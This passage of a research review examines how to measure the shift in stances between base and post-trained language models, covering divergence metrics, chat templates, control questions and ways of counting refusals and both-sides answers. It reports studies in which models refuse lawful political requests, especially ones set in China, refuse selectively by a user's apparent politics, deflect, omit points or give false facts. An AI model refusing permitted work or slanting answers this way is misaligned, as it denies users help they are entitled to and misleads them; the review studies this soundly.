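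### Consistency on related questions

Another way to compare models with people is to measure how much their answers vary between related questions, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. On Moore and colleagues' scale, where a complete reversal scores about 0.46, the Llama 3 70B base model averaged 0.12 on controversial US topics and its chat version averaged 0.19. The 84 people who answered questions on these topics averaged 0.29.

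The base model's scores varied the least across topics, which made it less like people than the chat model was. Its scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, while people's ranged from 0 to 0.44 and the chat model's from 0 to 0.45. A model that had absorbed the public's views might be expected to vary more on topics where people do, but a model with fairly flat answers would look steady on every topic.

Rewording a single question gave a different result for this pair. The Llama 3 chat model's answers varied about a third less than its base model's, while in the other pairs the base was usually steadier. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because people had to pick one of two answers, whereas the models' scores came from probabilities. A small change in a person's opinion can therefore look like a complete reversal, which probably explains some of the gap in the averages. It doesn't explain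 why the Llama 3 base model varied so little from topic to topic, because its chat version was scored the same way and varied as much as people did.

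## How much of the measured shift is formatting and style?

Survey studies reduce each reply to one of a few options. Comparing two models' full replies also picks up changes that those options miss, such as a new argument or a warning. But full replies include greetings and bullet points, so two models can look very far apart while taking the same position. Prompt formatting can distort multiple-choice results too, because researchers often give the base and post-trained models different prompts.

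### Comparing whole replies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so KL divergence works for whole replies as well as for survey options. Call the probability of a reply y P(y) under the post-trained model and B(y) under the base. The sum now runs over infinitely many possible replies, so nobody can compute it directly. However, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits the divergence into one term for each token position n:

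KL(P‖B) = Σₙ E[ KL( P(next token | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ B(next token | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ) ]

E stands for the average over replies that P writes. Statisticians call this the chain rule.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways of estimating the total. The simplest is to sample some replies from P, compute log₂ [P(y) / B(y)] for each, and average the results. This estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. The paper's own method computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of each sampled reply, then adds up the results along the reply. This is also right on average, is never noisier than the simple method, and requires no extra computation.

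Stance may account for little of the measured shift, as an invented example shows. The post-trained model opens with "Great" 99% of the time and the base model 0.1% of the time, which adds about 9.8 bits. At each of five places in the reply, the post-trained model starts a bullet point with a probability of 95% and the base model with a probability of 5%, which together adds another 19.1 bits. The base model says yes 90% of the time and the post-trained model says no 90% of the time, but this reversal adds only 2.5 bits, or 8% of the total of 31.4.

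The reversal adds so little to the measured shift because both models get the same text at each position. Once a reply contains the word "no", the base model also tends to continue with arguments for no, so the later positions add hardly anything, even when that one word has reversed the whole reply.

Formatting can account for almost all of the measured shift at a single token position. When Bladon and Bent asked the GLM 4 assistant to pick country A or country B, it put almost all of its first-token probability on a line break, while its base model put at least 99% on the letters A and B. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions was about as large as possible, but none of it reflected a difference in views about the countries. Adding the line break to the prompt fixed this, as adding the bracket did for Yi, and raised the combined probability of A and B to at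 least 0.91.

If every reply has exactly one stance, the total divides neatly:

KL(replies) = KL(stances) + KL(replies within each stance)

The second term is an average over the stances, weighted by how often the post-trained model takes each one. In the example it is 28.9 bits. A researcher could estimate the total from token probabilities, estimate the stance term by classifying the replies, and subtract. The remainder includes style, but also different facts and different arguments for the same position.

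### Where along a reply the models differ

In an influential comparison, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) suggested that post-training mostly changes style. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. Of these tokens, 77.7% were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in its top three. Most of the rest were words such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or words from refusals and safety warnings. The models diverged less as the reply went on, and after about five tokens the chat model's choice on average ranked better than fifth in the base model.

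These figures are a poor measure of shift on contested questions. Suppose a base model has a 60% chance of saying yes and a 30% chance of saying no, and the chat model says no. "No" is the base model's second choice, so it counts towards the 92.2%, even though the answer has reversed. Ranks also don't show sharpening, since a token that goes from 51% to 99% ranks first both before and after. In a reply about abortion, "However" is not just a stylistic word if it introduces the other side's case.

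The falling divergence is also less surprising because even a base model will probably continue with a refusal after "I'm sorry, but I can't".

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the analysis with models of up to 70B parameters and found that the disagreements cluster where the base model is uncertain. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B gave its most likely token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the cases in which the chat model's choice was outside the base model's top three. If the same holds for contested questions, post-training could easily change the word that decides the stance when the base model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities.

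Reinforcement learning seems to change even fewer positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026), a team at Alibaba compared the Qwen 2.5 32B base with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence at every position in their solutions to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with a method called DAPO and at more than 98% for the other version, SimpleRL. The changes were largest at the start of a solution, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, throughout the reply. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same contrast using Lin and colleagues' method, and many of the tokens that fine-tuning shifted were related to formatting.

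The few positions that changed had a large effect on accuracy. When the Alibaba team inserted a small fraction of the reinforcement-learned model's tokens into the base model's solutions, the base model's accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

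This experiment would be worth repeating on contested questions. Replacing the greeting and headings in an assistant's answer with the base model's choices would show whether those tokens are only style or also affect the assistant's stance.

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that terms such as "knowledge" and "formats" were never precise. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, and found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. This definition is clearer, but a change that is superficial in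 this sense can still make a very large difference to users. For example, a model that followed the short instruction "Argue against whatever you would normally support" would reverse every one of its positions.

### Separating the chat template from the weights

Most studies give the base model plain text and the post-trained model its chat template, the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The two models then differ in both their weights and their input. To separate the two effects, a researcher can run both models in both formats and compare, for example, the share of replies that support a policy.

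| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Post-trained | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In the usual comparison, support rises from 0.30 to 0.70, a change of 0.40. Switching from the base weights to the post-trained weights in plain text adds 0.20, and then adding the template adds the other 0.20. Adding the template first raises support by 0.12, and switching the weights then adds 0.28. The weights therefore account for 50% to 70% of the change, depending on the order.

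The range exists because the template has a bigger effect on the post-trained model (0.20) than on the base (0.12). This is unsurprising, since a model learns what the template's markers mean during post-training. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a paper should publish all four figures. If it needs a single estimate for the weights, the average of 0.24 is reasonable. The full 0.40 is still the relevant number for someone who wants to know how a chatbot differs from its base in practice, because chatbots always run with a template.

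This arithmetic works for signed changes such as a rise in support, but not for distances, which don't simply add up.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight matched pairs of base and post-trained models in three of the four cells, using prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. The base models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of replies. The post-trained models gave them in 36% of replies with plain text and 53% with the template. Changing the weights added 24 percentage points, and adding the template added another 17. Maczan didn't test the base models with the template, so we can't tell how much this split depends on the order of the two changes.

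In one case from the same experiment, the two effects worked in opposite directions. Claims of inner experience, such as "I feel", rose from 5.5% in the base models to 15% in the post-trained models with plain text, then fell to 1% with the template. The usual comparison, between base models with plain text and post-trained models with the template, would show only the net drop of 4.5 points, not the 9.5-point rise and 14-point fall behind it.

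A much larger study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), tested base and post-trained models both with plain text and with the template. It had 120 matched pairs predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both had the template.

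Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights and not the format. That is mostly right, but the ratio drops by almost half, which suggests that format also contributes, though it is hard to say how much. They excluded pairs with low answer mass, so the three ratios may not cover the same pairs, and a count of wins doesn't show how large each win was.

The weights also seem to matter most for how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in both formats on factual multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied the log-odds gap between a model's top two answers by about 2 to 20. This increase was in the weights for the Llama, Tülu and OLMo models, but part of it depended on the template for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral.

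The base-with-template cell can be hard to fill. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish when its input contained the template's markers. Shapira and colleagues and Yao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by writing the start of the answer themselves and reading the probabilities of the possible next options. For free text, a researcher may have to leave the cell empty and report only the plain-text effect of the weights.

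Some researchers prefer to drop the chat template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their outputs, calls this a fairer comparison and found that it improved accuracy by 1 to 3%. It is fairer in that both models get the same input, but it tests the assistant in a format that its developer didn't train it for and that users never see.

The template can also produce sharpening by itself. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the template with a bare instruction in the same five post-trained models. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the bare instruction produced stories on sport, health and politics, while the template produced overwhelmingly science stories. Across nine tasks, replies were less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Even plain-text labels for the user and the assistant reduced variety, so removing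 only the special markers doesn't eliminate the effect. A study that finds much lower entropy in a post-trained model should check how much of the drop remains in plain text without these labels.

### Answer formats, wording and sampling

Changing a question's answer format can change a result as much as changing the model. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked three post-trained models questions about gender as multiple choice, on an agreement scale and in free text. On a test of stereotypes, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, partly because it could answer in free text without naming anyone. On Pew questions, Mistral's answers were the closest to the public's in multiple choice and free text but the furthest on agreement scales. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern.

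The tests included no base models. But if formats affect three assistants so differently, they probably affect a base model and its assistant differently too, and the measured shift will then depend on the format.

Bladon and Bent's results suggest that changing the format affects the size of a preference more than its direction. They let each post-trained model write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing a country, then measured its log-odds at the final letter. For six of the seven models, the log-odds had the same sign as in the forced choice. But Qwen's preference for China fell from 2.91 to 0.84, while Gemma's preference against China grew from 1.01 to 4.65.

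Small differences in wording between the base and post-trained prompts could also cause a shift. Bladon and Bent put a hedging sentence, which mentioned valid perspectives on both sides, before the question only for post-trained models. They tested its effect by removing it from the post-trained prompts and, separately, adding it to the base prompts. Qwen's shift stayed between 3.20 and 3.35 log-odds, and Mistral's between -2.58 and -2.27. The hedge clearly didn't cause these shifts, but they checked only two of the seven model pairs. Three other wordings of the question never changed the direction of a preference but changed its size by up to 30%.

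An explicit request for neutrality had a much bigger effect. Telling the post-trained Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37. If a study included such an instruction for only one model in a pair, its estimate of the shift could easily be badly wrong.

Prompts can also contain a stance that the researcher didn't intend. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared prompts made by inserting phrases into fixed sentences with prompts a language model wrote from scratch. The fixed sentences drew more polarised replies, even when they were supposed to sound neutral. One inserted phrase referred to the Russian invasion of Ukraine "being justified", and models gave strongly pro-Ukraine replies, while the model-written prompts on the war mostly got nuanced replies. If post-trained models push back against loaded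 wording more than base models do, that difference will look like a political shift.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of prompt wording and sampling settings in four post-trained models. Prompt wording significantly affected the economic score, and less consistently the social one. Neither temperature nor limiting the choice to the most likely tokens had a significant effect, and the number of candidate replies kept in parallel mattered for only one model.

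Temperature matters more than this suggests when measuring a distance. The Political Compass combines 62 answers into two scores, so random variation in single answers tends to cancel. But when an answer is a single token, temperature divides the log-odds between the options. A model that says yes 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. Comparing this model with itself at 1 and at 0 would give a total variation distance of 0.40. Both models in a pair therefore need the same temperature, unless the researcher is testing how sampling affects the gap.

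Reply length also distorts the measured shift. The divergence over a reply is a sum over tokens, so longer replies usually have larger totals. But if the total is divided by the number of tokens, a model that adds three paragraphs of unremarkable text will seem to have moved less. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving both models the same opening text from the same kind of source and keeping their continuations equal in length.

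Reply length is easier to control for when measuring style than when measuring stance. A longer reply has more room for a second point of view, so a judge may label it neutral more often. Cutting the base model's and the assistant's replies to the same length gives them equal room, but it can cut off the assistant's conclusion, which may come at the end.

A simple precaution is to report style separately. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports reply length, the share of replies that contain headings, bold text or lists, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' use of function words such as "the" and "of". Much of the originality that one training method in that study seemed to add was a change of style, since the method also made replies longer, doubled the use of lists and changed the function words more than any other method did.

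### Control questions

Asking both models uncontested control questions in exactly the same way shows how much their answers differ when there is nothing to disagree about. In an invented example, the share of yes answers rises from the base model to the post-trained one by 0.40 on contested questions and by 0.15 on the controls. A general change in format or answering style doesn't easily explain the extra 0.25.

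Subtracting the shift on control questions makes sense only if those answers could have moved as far as the contested ones. If both models answer yes 99% of the time when asked whether murder should be illegal, the shift will be close to zero however much the formatting changed. Maczan's controls have this weakness. He asked factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, and the models hardly ever mentioned themselves with or without the template. Nobody would expect them to on such questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether the template has a general effect on style. Better controls are questions on which the base model is about as uncertain as it is on the contested ones.

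Moore and colleagues built a large set of questions that includes uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving. GPT-4 classified the topics as controversial or uncontroversial, and people's ratings broadly agreed. The set would be a good source of controls, but it needs rebalancing first. On US topics in English, answering yes meant support for 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. If post-training only made a model say yes more often, and no meant the opposite stance, measured support would rise about three times as much on the uncontroversial questions.

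Different artefacts also need different controls. Asking a model to pick a number is a good control for sharpening, since all 15 post-trained models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* concentrated their answers more than their bases did. To control for the effect of words in the prompt, Yao and colleagues used a sentence that names an option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B." On one set of questions, this had between half and all of the effect of telling the model that a professor had said the answer was B. Without the control, nearly all of that effect would have looked like deference to an expert.

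A control can also contain the signal it is meant to exclude. Bladon and Bent replaced real countries with invented ones, some with names that hint at a language. The post-trained Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong the most (+0.88) and the English-sounding Bretherland the least (-1.03). If they had subtracted the scores for these names as a neutral baseline, they would have removed part of the bias they were trying to measure.

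Fine-tuning on politically neutral data can also serve as a control. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four models on four politically neutral datasets and four political ones, and checked whether the two Political Compass scores changed. The neutral data changed a score significantly in 26 of 32 cases, and the political data in 24 of 32. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, and the models had already been post-trained. Still, a significant change in a Political Compass score after post-training is very weak evidence that the training data had political content.

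## How should refusals and both-sides answers be counted?

Many replies to a contested question take no side. A model can refuse, set out both sides, change the subject or write something unusable. The size of the shift a study finds can depend on how it counts these replies.

### One shift, several results

In an invented example, a base model refuses a yes-or-no question 5% of the time, and its post-trained version refuses it 60% of the time. When they answer, both models split evenly between yes and no. If a researcher drops the refusals and rescales the rest, both models are at 50% yes and 50% no, and the total variation distance between them is 0. If she treats refusal as a third category, the base model has 47.5% yes, 47.5% no and 5% refusals, the post-trained model has 20% yes, 20% no and 60% refusals, and the distance is 0.55.

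Even with the extra category, total variation can miss a lean toward yes or no. Suppose a second post-trained model also refuses 60% of the time, but says yes in 80% of the answers it does give. Its distribution is 32% yes, 8% no and 60% refusals, and its distance from the base is again 0.55. Yes and no both lost probability to refusal, so the distance equals the increase in refusals and doesn't reflect the lean toward yes.

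KL divergence does pick up the lean, and it divides here just as it does for whole replies. With P for the post-trained model, B for the base and r for the share of P's replies that are refusals:

KL(P‖B) = KL(refusing or answering) + (1 − r) × KL(yes or no, among answers)

For the second model, the first part is 1.65 bits and the second part, the lean, is 0.11 bits. The lean is only about 6% of the total, although an auditor would probably care about it most.

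Some researchers instead score each refusal at the midpoint of the scale. If no is 0 and yes is 10, the second model averages 8.0 among its answers but 6.2 with refusals scored at 5. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, shows that this can hide strong positions. Scripted users with randomly assigned political views chatted with six AI systems, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position in only about a quarter of its replies. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), those positions averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as much as 8.2 for others, but the system looks moderate when refusals are scored at 5.

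It is better to report the change in refusals separately from the change among answers. Both post-trained models refuse 55 points more often than the base model, but only the second model's answers shift, by 30 points towards yes.

### When the models answer different questions

The change among answers can mislead if the two models answer different questions. Suppose a survey has 50 questions, and the base refuses each one 5% of the time. Its answers are 80% yes on each of 20 questions and 30% yes on each of the other 30, for an average of 50%. The post-trained model always answers the first 20, still with 80% yes, and always refuses the other 30. Its overall refusal rate is therefore 60%, and 80% of its answers are yes. These totals match those of the second model above, but here the share of yes answers hasn't changed on any question the post-trained model still answers.

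Comparing only the 20 questions that both models answer gives the correct shift of zero for those questions, but it leaves out the other 30, which may well be the most contested.

Researchers can also calculate how much difference the missing answers could make. Timoneda uses Lee bounds, a method from economics, to do this when comparing a system's answers to different users. Applied to a matched pair, the method assumes that the base would answer anything the post-trained model answers. Some of the base's answers then have no counterpart, but nobody knows which. The researcher removes that number of answers from the base's total in two separate calculations, taking out as many yes answers as possible in the first and as many no answers as possible in the second.

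If the base model answers 95% of the time and the post-trained model 85%, the researcher removes about 10.5% of the base model's answers. If those answers were evenly split between yes and no, the remainder would be between 44% and 56% yes, depending on which were removed. A post-trained model whose answers are 80% yes has therefore shifted by 24 to 36 points. If the post-trained model instead refuses 60% of the time, the researcher has to remove 58% of the base model's answers. The remainder could then be anywhere from all no to all yes, so the method doesn't narrow the range.

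There is good evidence that refusals are selective. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models declined the same question more often when a short biography made the user seem conservative. Among the five models that refused at least 1% of the time, refusal rates ranged from 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Timoneda found the opposite pattern in Claude Opus 4.8, which took a position on abortion in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and only 3% to everyone else. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku estimated Donald Trump's popularity but declined to estimate Kamala Harris's.

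Selective refusal can also tilt the answers that remain. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested matched base and post-trained models on questions about social groups that don't give enough information for an answer, so "unknown" is the fair choice. After post-training, Llama 3.2 3B chose "unknown" much more often. But it gave up more of its anti-stereotypical answers than its stereotypical ones, and its bias score rose from 12.0 to 15.7 on a scale from −100 to 100. The score rose even though the formula multiplies the model's lean by the share of questions it answers with something other than "unknown", which pulls the score towards zero when the model often says "unknown". These aren't contested questions in the sense used here, but the same could happen with a model that refuses more often on one side of a policy debate.

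### What counts as a refusal?

A refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asked models to help with one side of an issue and counted refusals separately from replies that included unrequested opposing arguments. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the time and added opposing arguments 37% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 3% and 42%.

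Timoneda asked for the system's own view and counted a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. By that rule, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time on abortion and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92%. "Claude's refusal rate" could therefore mean 3% or 92%, depending on the study, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the Claude versions differ.

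Timoneda also separates a both-sides answer from a middle position. An answer that presents the real merit of both sides as the system's own opinion takes a position near the centre of the scale, while one that only lists the arguments takes no position. Most surveys would record both answers as "neutral".

For a matched pair, at least six categories seem useful. The examples are possible replies to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?"

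| Reply | Category |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it should" | Takes a side |
| "A small rise would be the best compromise" | Middle position |
| Arguments for and against, with no view of its own | Both-sides answer |
| "I can't discuss political topics" | Refusal |
| An explanation of which agency sets the minimum wage | Deflection |
| Five more exam questions | Unusable |

The last category matters mainly for base models. Weeber and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people's answers to their survey tasks were invalid, so human surveys can safely drop such answers. The rates for base models were far higher. If 20% of a base model's replies are unusable and its post-trained version refuses 20% of the time, counting both as "no answer" would show no change.

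### Refusals before and after post-training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), the best-known comparison of refusals in base and post-trained models, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average and the chat versions 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

The refusal counts include only replies that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This method probably misses some refusals, particularly from base models, which phrase them less predictably. Kissane and colleagues also warned against relying on the exact rates because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

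A test described in the comments on their post shows how large this effect can be. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when the prompt also included a sentence or two describing a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of these refusals were statements that the model didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. The measured effect of post-training on refusals could therefore be large or nonexistent, depending on the prompt given to the base model.

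But harmful requests aren't contested questions. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help someone build a bomb, and developers train their models to refuse such requests. A rise from 48% to 90% on them is almost no evidence of how often post-training makes a model decline to give an opinion on immigration.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant figures. The researchers collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They asked models to choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure" for each post, using five differently worded prompts. This table gives the results for three matched pairs. Agreement measures how consistent a model's stance was across the prompts.

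| Pair | Neutral, base | Neutral, post-trained | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, only support or oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 56.9% to 61.7% | 70.1% to 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% to 49.5% | 67.8% to 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 56.5% to 54.2% | 63.0% to 70.3% |

The total variation distance between two models is at least as large as the change in any one category's share of answers. If neutral counts as a category, the two Gemma models are therefore at least 0.19 apart, and the Llama and Qwen pairs are each at least 0.11 apart. If a researcher drops the neutral answers, the distance could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

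The counting rule also changes the conclusion about consistency. With all answers included, post-training made Gemma much less consistent and Qwen slightly less. Without the "neutral" and "not sure" answers, Gemma was about as consistent as before post-training, and Qwen was clearly more consistent. Many of the post-trained models' inconsistencies were between taking a side and staying neutral, which is much milder than switching sides.

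These figures measure how often a model picks the word "neutral" from a list, so they may not match how often it declines to take a side in conversation. Base models also tend to pick the first options in a list. If "neutral" always came after "support" and "oppose", that tendency could have lowered the base models' figures and could explain part of the increase.

### Political refusals in Chinese-developed models

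The most detailed recent work on political refusals covers models developed in China, where the law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics.

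A high refusal rate could mean just that a model is cautious about politics in general. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They made three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

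Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Each model received the same request in all three settings, so general caution can't explain the gap. Mentioning a place can't explain it either, because refusal rates were similar for foreign and invented places. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, refusing 22.9% of those requests and almost none of the others.

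The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests only to express an opinion (32.6%). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% and 23.6% respectively. This resembles what researchers have found about Chinese social media, where censors target collective action more often than criticism.

Comparing totals between countries was much less informative than changing one detail within the same model. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider on harmful political requests than on other harmful requests. But this difference wasn't statistically significant, and it fell to −0.9 points when they left out the two most permissive American models.

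*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, uses a simpler version of this approach. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of those critical of China. Averaging the two kinds of request would make DeepSeek look more cautious than Claude in general, even though it complied less often only on the requests critical of China.

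None of this work shows which phase of training is responsible. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, whose refusals could come from pre-training data, post-training or a filter on the developer's server. They counted requests blocked by a platform's filter as refusals, which was reasonable for studying what users encounter but makes the source harder to identify. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about a foreign country. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from the models' weights, but both pre-training and post-training change the weights.

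Giving the same requests to a matched pair, such as Qwen 2.5 7B and its base model, could help separate the effects of the two phases. The prompt would have to present each request as part of a conversation so that the base model would reply to it. If the base model helped equally with petitions in Shanghai and Atlanta but the post-trained model didn't, post-training would be the likely cause.

### Deflection and slanted answers

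Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese and found that the models often deflected instead of refusing, for example by pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified, unhelpful replies. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 42 points smaller in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help removed only part of that difference.

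A model can also answer but get the facts wrong, and a count of refusals would include that as a normal answer. Pan and Xu counted replies that missed every key part of the correct answer. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's replies in Chinese, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese-developed model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This may have been censorship or an ordinary mistake by a weak model, and we can't tell which from a single reply.

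Omissions are harder to detect than refusals. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call an explicit refusal hard censorship and a selective omission soft censorship. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. A second model checked whether each description mentioned points such as alleged war crimes or contributions to human rights. They counted an omission when a model left out a point that most models mentioned. Models tended to either refuse or omit, but rarely did both, so ranking them by refusals alone could make a model that omits a lot look open.

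Their method can't detect a missing point if most models leave it out. With a matched pair, a researcher could also use the base model as a reference by sampling it many times, listing the points it makes often and checking which ones the post-trained model never makes. Some of the missing points would be false or irrelevant, so someone would have to judge whether each one belonged in a good answer.

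Models can also refuse at equal rates on both sides and still show a slant in the answers they give. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused to give opinions about permissive and repressive governments at similar rates, but the opinions they gave were more favourable to the permissive ones. Many readers will think models should respond this way, but a report on refusals alone would have missed the difference.

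Some slant could come from pre-training. Fortune (2026) reports a *Nature* study in which several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. An omission or a slanted phrase in a post-trained model's answer is therefore not enough to show that post-training caused it.

### From one side to both sides

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied both-sides answers in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They sampled five replies to each of 434 disputed yes-or-no questions from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

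Most of the base model's replies were a plain yes or no, and relatively few gave both sides. The chat model mostly gave both sides, and its five replies to the same question took the same stance much more often than the base model's did. Its wording also varied less. Lake and colleagues measured the overlap between two replies as the number of word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap between replies from the same model averaged 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model.

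The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long, and length can affect this kind of overlap. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were about a quarter as long as the chat model's and had an even higher overlap of 0.45.

So replies differed less from one another, but each one covered a wider range of views. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one reply covers the range of reasonable views. If a base model says yes half the time and no half the time, a user who asks once sees one side, while a user who asks five times has a 94% chance of seeing both. With a chat model that always gives both sides, the user sees both after asking once.

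A researcher who scores each both-sides answer as half a yes and half a no would find no shift between these two models. Counting both-sides answers as a separate category would put the models at the maximum distance of 1. The second result is closer to what a user would notice, but it would be wrong to call it a change of opinion.

Lake and colleagues argue that the chat model lost little useful information, because when a base reply contained something that the chat reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base reply as unhelpful. This evidence is more reassuring about advice than about politics. The detailed results come from 50 open-ended questions on subjects such as time management, and GPT-4 might well rate a political opinion as unhelpful because it is blunt.

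Some of the disputed questions are also poor tests of balance. One is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where giving both sides equal weight would be a mistake. A high share of both-sides answers is a good sign only on questions where such answers are appropriate.

Lake and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from the base model without training it. When they put three example questions with human-written answers in the prompt, the base model's stances became more consistent, its average word overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23, and its replies became more than five times as long.

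The base model imitated the chat model most closely when its prompt contained example chat replies and a summary of the reply it was supposed to imitate. Of five base-model replies to each question, the one most similar to a real chat reply was kept. The average similarity on the disputed questions was 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two chat replies to the same question. On the 50 open-ended questions, the figures were 0.33 and 0.34.

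This shows that the base model could already write replies much like the chat model's. It is weaker evidence about stance, because the summary gave the base model the content of the answer, including any position. Comparing the best of five base replies with the average chat reply also favours the base model. A user who types a question into a base model doesn't provide this help, so the result doesn't make the shift in ordinary use any smaller.

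### Does forced choice create the lean?

Because agree-or-disagree items rule out a balanced reply, Tam questions the many studies that find a left-leaning bias. The side a model picks may depend on the item's wording and on habits from training that have little to do with politics. She argues that this kind of test can't distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one whose forced answers happen to match them.

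The argument is right about what most users see. Suppose a model gives both sides whenever it can and always says yes when forced to choose. A forced-choice survey would record 100% yes, but if one user in ten insists on a choice, only that tenth of users would get a yes.

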